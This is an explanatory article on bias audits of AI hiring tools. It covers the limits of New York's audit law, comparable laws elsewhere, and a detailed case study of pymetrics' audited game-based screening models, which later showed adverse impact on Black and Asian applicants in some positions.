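Under the city's rules, an auditor must not have helped develop, distribute or use the tool. During the audit, the auditor must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a significant financial interest in either. But the client can choose the auditor and pay for the work. The city does not approve auditors, and a client that dislikes one auditor's methods can go to another next year. Gerchick and colleagues mention licensing auditors and rewarding those who uncover bias as possible remedies.

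The researchers also found claims that the evidence could not support. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but did not publish the number of applicants in each group. One auditor gave tools a "pass" even when most applicants' race or sex was missing, and the researchers found no published audit in which it had failed a tool. That doesn't prove the auditor passes every tool, since clients may keep bad results private.

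Even a correct calculation can mislead if someone chose the data to get a good result, a practice researchers call discrimination-hacking. The city lets an employer limit an audit to one region or period, and its guidance adds only that the audit should explain why. Suppose a tool's true selection rates are 40% for men and 28% for women, an impact ratio of 0.70, and 300 of each apply every quarter. The measured ratio will reach 0.8 by chance in about one quarter in eight. An employer that checks four quarters and submits the best one has about a 40% chance of showing a ratio of at least 0.8. A rule that fixed the period in advance would prevent this.

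Repeating audits each year partly guards against lucky results, which are unlikely to recur every time. But Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 follow-ups to only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and some of those follow-ups appeared to use data from the same period as the first audit.

### Are imperfect audits better than none?

A defender of the law can reply that even a poor audit leaves a record. Wright and colleagues accept that the public knows more about some hiring tools because of the law. Without the published audits, Gerchick and colleagues could not have shown how much data was missing, and the state's auditors would have had no reports to check the city's reviews against. The records may also become more useful if researchers can compare the same tool across several years.

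This is a good argument for publication, but a weaker one for the audits as they stand. Employers often posted a new report at the same web address as the old one, so earlier results survive mainly because researchers saved copies. A record based on random scores has no value however long it lasts, and it may do harm if applicants or managers take it as proof that a tool is fair. Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers file every audit with the regulator, in a standard format, in a permanent public archive. That would prevent the loss of records at little cost, but it would not fix pooled data or lead employers with bad results to disclose them, which would take inspections and larger penalties.

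### What other laws require

Few other US laws have copied New York's audit requirement. Since 1 January 2026, it has been a civil rights violation in Illinois for employers to use AI in employment decisions in a way that discriminates against a protected group, even unintentionally. The law also bans using postcodes as a proxy for such groups and requires employers to tell workers when they use AI for these decisions. As of June 2026, the state had postponed its detailed rules on these notices, according to *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026).

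Connecticut's law, SB 5, takes effect on 1 October 2027. It requires employers to tell applicants and workers about a tool, including its purpose and the personal data it analyses, but does not require them to have it audited. Employers cannot defend themselves against a discrimination claim by blaming the tool, but courts may consider evidence that they tested it for bias. This reverses the incentive in New York, where the main legal effect of an unfavourable audit is to help people suing the employer. California's regulators are also paying closer attention to hiring software, according to PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026).

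In April 2025, by contrast, an executive order directed federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability, the legal responsibility for unintended adverse impact. In June 2026, the federal government argued in a memo that such enforcement contradicts Title VII (Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*). Neither document changes Title VII, so workers can still sue. But with fewer federal investigations, more of the evidence will have to come from private claimants, who must ask a court for access to the tool's records. Current lawsuits against the software companies Workday and Eightfold AI may also determine whether vendors, which Local Law 144 does not regulate, share the legal risk.

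The European Union puts the main duty on developers. Article 10 of its AI Act, which became law in 2024, applies to high-risk systems, including those that screen job applicants. Developers must use data that represents the people the system will serve, examine it for biases that could lead to discrimination, and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. For hiring tools, the developer checks its own compliance, so the act does not require an outside audit like New York's.

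The act does address the missing data that weakens many New York audits. European privacy law restricts the use of sensitive information such as ethnic origin, health and sexual orientation. As passed, Article 10 lets developers of high-risk systems process this information when strictly necessary to find and correct bias, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must limit who can see it, keep it from other parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The ban on sharing protects the people in the data but could make it harder for an outside auditor to repeat the developer's test.

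The act originally set these duties to start in August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for systems such as hiring tools, partly because the technical standards were not ready. One of these standards is prEN 18283, a European draft on managing bias. Article 10 sets no metric, sample size or largest acceptable gap, so developers will look to standards like this one for the details that New York's rules also left open.

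## What happened at a hiring company that debiased its models and had them audited?

The hiring-software company pymetrics took more precautions against bias than most. It kept race and sex out of its models' inputs, tested each model for adverse impact before release, and paid university researchers to examine its code. It also said it retested models every year on real applicants. Even so, a study of its recommendations from 2018 to 2022 found adverse impact on Black applicants in about a tenth of the positions with enough data to assess.

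### From games to a recommendation

Instead of reading CVs, pymetrics scored the way applicants played 12 or 16 short online games. It adapted the core games from published psychological experiments and used them to measure traits such as risk-taking, planning and trust. There was no winning or losing. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, describe how the company built a model for each employer:

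1. The employer picked at least 50 current staff who were good at the job, and they played the games.
2. pymetrics drew a comparison group from its database of past players.
3. It trained a model to tell the two groups apart.
4. It ran the model on a separate test group, usually more than 10,000 past players who had stated their race and sex, with equal numbers from each group.
5. It searched for the set of game features that gave the best predictions while meeting the four-fifths rule, and released that model.

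If no model passed, pymetrics could ask the employer to choose its example staff differently, or release nothing.

A model had to pass at two cut-offs, because employers usually saw applicants in three bands, divided at the 50th and 70th percentiles. Suppose a model puts 50% of white players and 42% of Black players above the lower cut-off, and 30% and 23% above the higher one. The impact ratios are 0.84 and 0.77, so the model fails and the search continues.

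The models were trained to identify applicants who resembled an employer's current staff, so they could pick up bias from past hiring. The four-fifths test was meant to stop that bias from affecting applicants.

### What the auditors checked

Researchers at Northeastern University audited the system in summer 2020. pymetrics funded the work through a grant to the university and paid in full before it saw the findings. The contract let the auditors publish bad results after giving the company 30 days to fix any problems. Four pymetrics employees are co-authors of the 2021 paper, which states that they did not alter the audit's methods or results.

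The auditors received the code behind seven completed models, but the data for only one of them.

| Question | Finding |
|---|---|
| Does the code apply the four-fifths rule correctly? | Yes, for two sexes and five racial or ethnic groups |
| Do the models use race or sex as inputs? | No, and the training data held no obvious proxies such as postcodes |
| Can an employer get a biased model released by supplying distorted staff data? | The auditors tried and failed. Either no model passed or the search found one that met the rule |
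| Can a pymetrics employee release a biased model? | The software would not prevent it, but a colleague had to review each model and a checklist of over 100 questions |
| Does the way pymetrics fills in missing game data distort the test? | Black players had more missing data, but other ways of filling it in gave similar impact ratios |

*Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, the fuller report by Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, concluded that pymetrics had passed, within stated limits. The auditors had agreed not to question the choice of the four-fifths rule and not to test combinations of race and gender, such as Black women. They also did not examine whether the games predict job performance, or cover models that pymetrics had customised for particular employers. Such customisation could mean testing different groups or replacing the four-fifths rule.

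The auditors also could not determine whether the test group resembled the applicants for a new job, because it consisted of people who had applied for other jobs in the past and chosen to state their race. The company said it retested live models on real applicants and replaced any that failed, which partly reassured Wilson and colleagues. But the audit did not cover that retesting, so it relied on a safeguard that nobody outside the company had checked.

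### Four million real applications

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, obtained the company's records of what its deployed models did. The data cover 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. The company could remove confidential information from the paper but could not veto it.

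With all positions pooled, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. This passes the four-fifths rule, which requires at least 0.80, as did pooled results that the company's own researchers had published earlier. Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately, because US guidelines assess adverse impact job by job. They left out positions with fewer than 30 applicants of known race.

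| Group | Recommended, all positions pooled | Positions assessed | Positions with adverse impact, uncorrected | Positions with adverse impact, corrected | Share of the group's applications sent to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 136 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 75 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 46 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 17 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

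For Black and Asian applicants, the figures in the last column, which use the corrected counts, are much higher than the share of positions because the affected positions drew many applications. Among Black applicants, 30.7% applied to at least one position with adverse impact on their group, as did 18.5% of Asian applicants. If pymetrics had recommended Black and Asian applicants at the same rate as the most-selected group in those positions, another 11,513 applications from Black people and 29,320 from Asian people would have gone forward.

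Results looked worse for the combinations of race and sex that the audit left out. About 44% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact on Black women. Part of the increase is probably because splitting people by both race and sex creates more groups, which tends to raise the highest group's rate, against which the others are compared.

### When a gap counted as adverse impact

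A position counted only if the impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. The researchers used a standard test for two proportions:

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √(p × (1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined. A z of 1.96 or more is significant at the 5% level. With 100 applicants in each group and rates of 60% and 40%, z is 2.8.

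Hundreds of such tests would produce many false alarms, so the researchers applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. It ranks the p-values (the chance of seeing a gap at least that large if none really exists) from smallest to largest. In a set of 772 tests, the result at rank k counts as significant if its p-value is at most 0.05 × k / 772, and so does every result with a smaller p-value. For the 100th smallest p-value, for example, the cutoff is about 0.0065. This keeps the expected share of false alarms among the significant results to about 5%. Dividing the 5% threshold by the number of tests would be stricter, requiring a p-value below 0.00007 in every test.

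The correction removed 54 of the 136 positions with apparent adverse impact on Black applicants. Some of those 54 may have had real gaps that were too small, or involved too few people, to pass the stricter test. The researchers note that the uncorrected results may matter as much in practice, because a regulator can choose to investigate a single employer.

The test also has a flaw in the other direction, which makes a gap look somewhat more unusual than it is. Each group is compared with whichever group did best in that position, and a small group may have come first by luck. The formula is meant for comparisons chosen in advance.

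### How pooling hid the gaps

Pooling can hide bias completely when the gaps run in opposite directions. In this example, 100 Black and 100 white people apply for each of two jobs.

| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio for the less-selected group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 80 | 60 | 0.75 (white) |
| Finance job | 40 | 60 | 0.67 (Black) |
| Pooled | 120 of 200 | 120 of 200 | 1.00 |

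Both jobs fail the four-fifths rule, and both gaps are statistically significant, yet the pooled result is perfect. The researchers use a similar warehouse-and-finance example in Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*. In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, Dunham (2026) reports that Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, said they found roughly this pattern.

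The published figures suggest that dilution reduced the overall gap more than cancellation did. Only four positions showed adverse impact on white applicants, so large gaps in the opposite direction were rare. In the 82 positions with adverse impact on Black applicants, the 11,513 missing recommendations amount to 29 for every 100 applications from Black people. Those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black people, so the shortfall across all positions is only about 7 per 100.

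Pymetrics' internal guide, which Wilson and colleagues quote, already called for a separate test for each combination of position and location. New York's audit law, by contrast, lets employers rely on pooled data. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that regulators and auditors test each position instead.

That would leave 974 of the 1,746 positions, or 56%, untested for Black applicants because they did not have enough data. To get larger samples without mixing warehouse jobs with finance jobs, an auditor could combine positions that use the same model and cut-off and have similar applicants.

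### Why did models that had passed fail in use?

The researchers tested only one explanation, chance, and it cannot account for most of the 82 positions. They had no access to the company's development process, so they could not find out why models built to meet the four-fifths rule later broke it. Several causes fit the evidence, and more than one may have contributed.

The most likely explanation is a form of distribution shift that the auditors had warned about, a mismatch between the test group and a job's actual applicants. The auditors compared game features across racial groups and found significant differences in 18% to 33% of the comparisons, depending on the statistical test. If a job's Black and white applicants differ more from each other on those features than Black and white people in the test group did, the model's impact ratio will fall.

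Reusing a model for several positions would make a mismatch more likely. The dataset contains 555 models for 1,746 positions, so the average model was used for about three positions, each with its own applicants. Forty-two models were used for more than one company.

Some models may also have passed only narrowly. The company looked for the best predictions among models with an impact ratio above 0.8, so it had no strong reason to prefer 0.95 to 0.82. The measured ratios were estimates, and with about 2,000 people in each racial group and selection rates near 50%, the margin of error on a ratio of 0.8 is about 0.05 either way. Searching through many versions of a model also tends to favour those that scored well by chance.

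Other models may never have gone through the standard test, because employers could ask for changes to it. The study does not identify these models.

None of this explains why the annual retests did not catch more of the failures. Perhaps they caught some, and the company replaced the failing models after those models had screened applicants. But employers decided whether pymetrics could ask applicants about race, and where they refused, it could not have tested for racial bias using its own data. The company told the auditors that over 75% of players completed its demographic survey, but only 40% of applicants in the study's data had a recorded race.

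Someone with access to the models could tell some of these explanations apart by rerunning each failed model on its original test group. Passing again would suggest that the test group differed from the applicants, while failing would suggest a customised test or a mistake before release.

### Rejection by every employer

When many employers use one vendor, the same person may be rejected by all of them. The study also looked for this harm, which comparing racial groups would not reveal. pymetrics stored each applicant's game results for 330 days and reused them for other jobs, so a person who played badly one day could not replay the games for the next employer.

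Among people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation. If each position independently rejected the average 41.8% of applicants, the figure would be about 3%. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% got no recommendation, while independent decisions at that rate would leave almost nobody without one. The actual figures were also higher than the researchers' own baseline, which accounts for each position's rejection rate.

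They then had pymetrics score a random sample of applicants with 495 of its models. Each of the 939 people with usable results got recommendations from at least 52 models. But nobody applies for every job, so the researchers simulated people applying at random to jobs connected with their real choices. Applicants needed 25 applications to bring their risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

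For comparison, the researchers reanalysed an experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. Applicants in that experiment were rejected everywhere about as often as they would be if the companies decided independently. The researchers suggest that the excess at pymetrics may be specific to screening by a single vendor. However, the experiment's designers made the fictitious CVs about equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in ability. Employers judging independently would also tend to reject the weakest applicants repeatedly, so the comparison probably overstates the effect of sharing a vendor.

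### How far the findings go

The largest gap in the evidence is that 60% of applicants have no recorded race. Bommasani and colleagues expect this to make their totals too low, since they could not count affected people who did not state their race. That is reasonable for the number of people affected, but the share of positions with adverse impact could be too high or too low if people who state their race score differently from those who don't.

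The data show whom pymetrics recommended, but not whom employers hired. Positions drew an average of 2,404 applications, so the researchers think employers very probably rejected people whom pymetrics did not recommend. The researchers also treated every result as a yes or no, although some employers saw three or five bands.

Nobody measured how well applicants would have done the jobs, so the study's data cannot show the equal opportunity gap or how many of the missing recommendations would have gone to qualified people. Under US law, adverse impact can be enough to start an investigation, but it does not by itself make a hiring test illegal. US law does not cover every position in the study. Only 16% of applicants listed the United States as their country, more than half listed no country, and the most common city was London.

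The study has no data on how the same employers would have chosen applicants without pymetrics, so Stanford HAI's summary goes beyond the paper's findings when it claims that the tools "increase racial bias." The summary also describes the 26% figure as a share of Black applicants, when it is a share of their applications.

Another company bought pymetrics in August 2022, and the data end four months later. The results may not apply to its later products, or to tools that read CVs. The data agreement entitled pymetrics to start fixing any problems before the paper came out and to have those efforts described in it. The paper describes no such efforts and includes no reply from pymetrics or its new owner.
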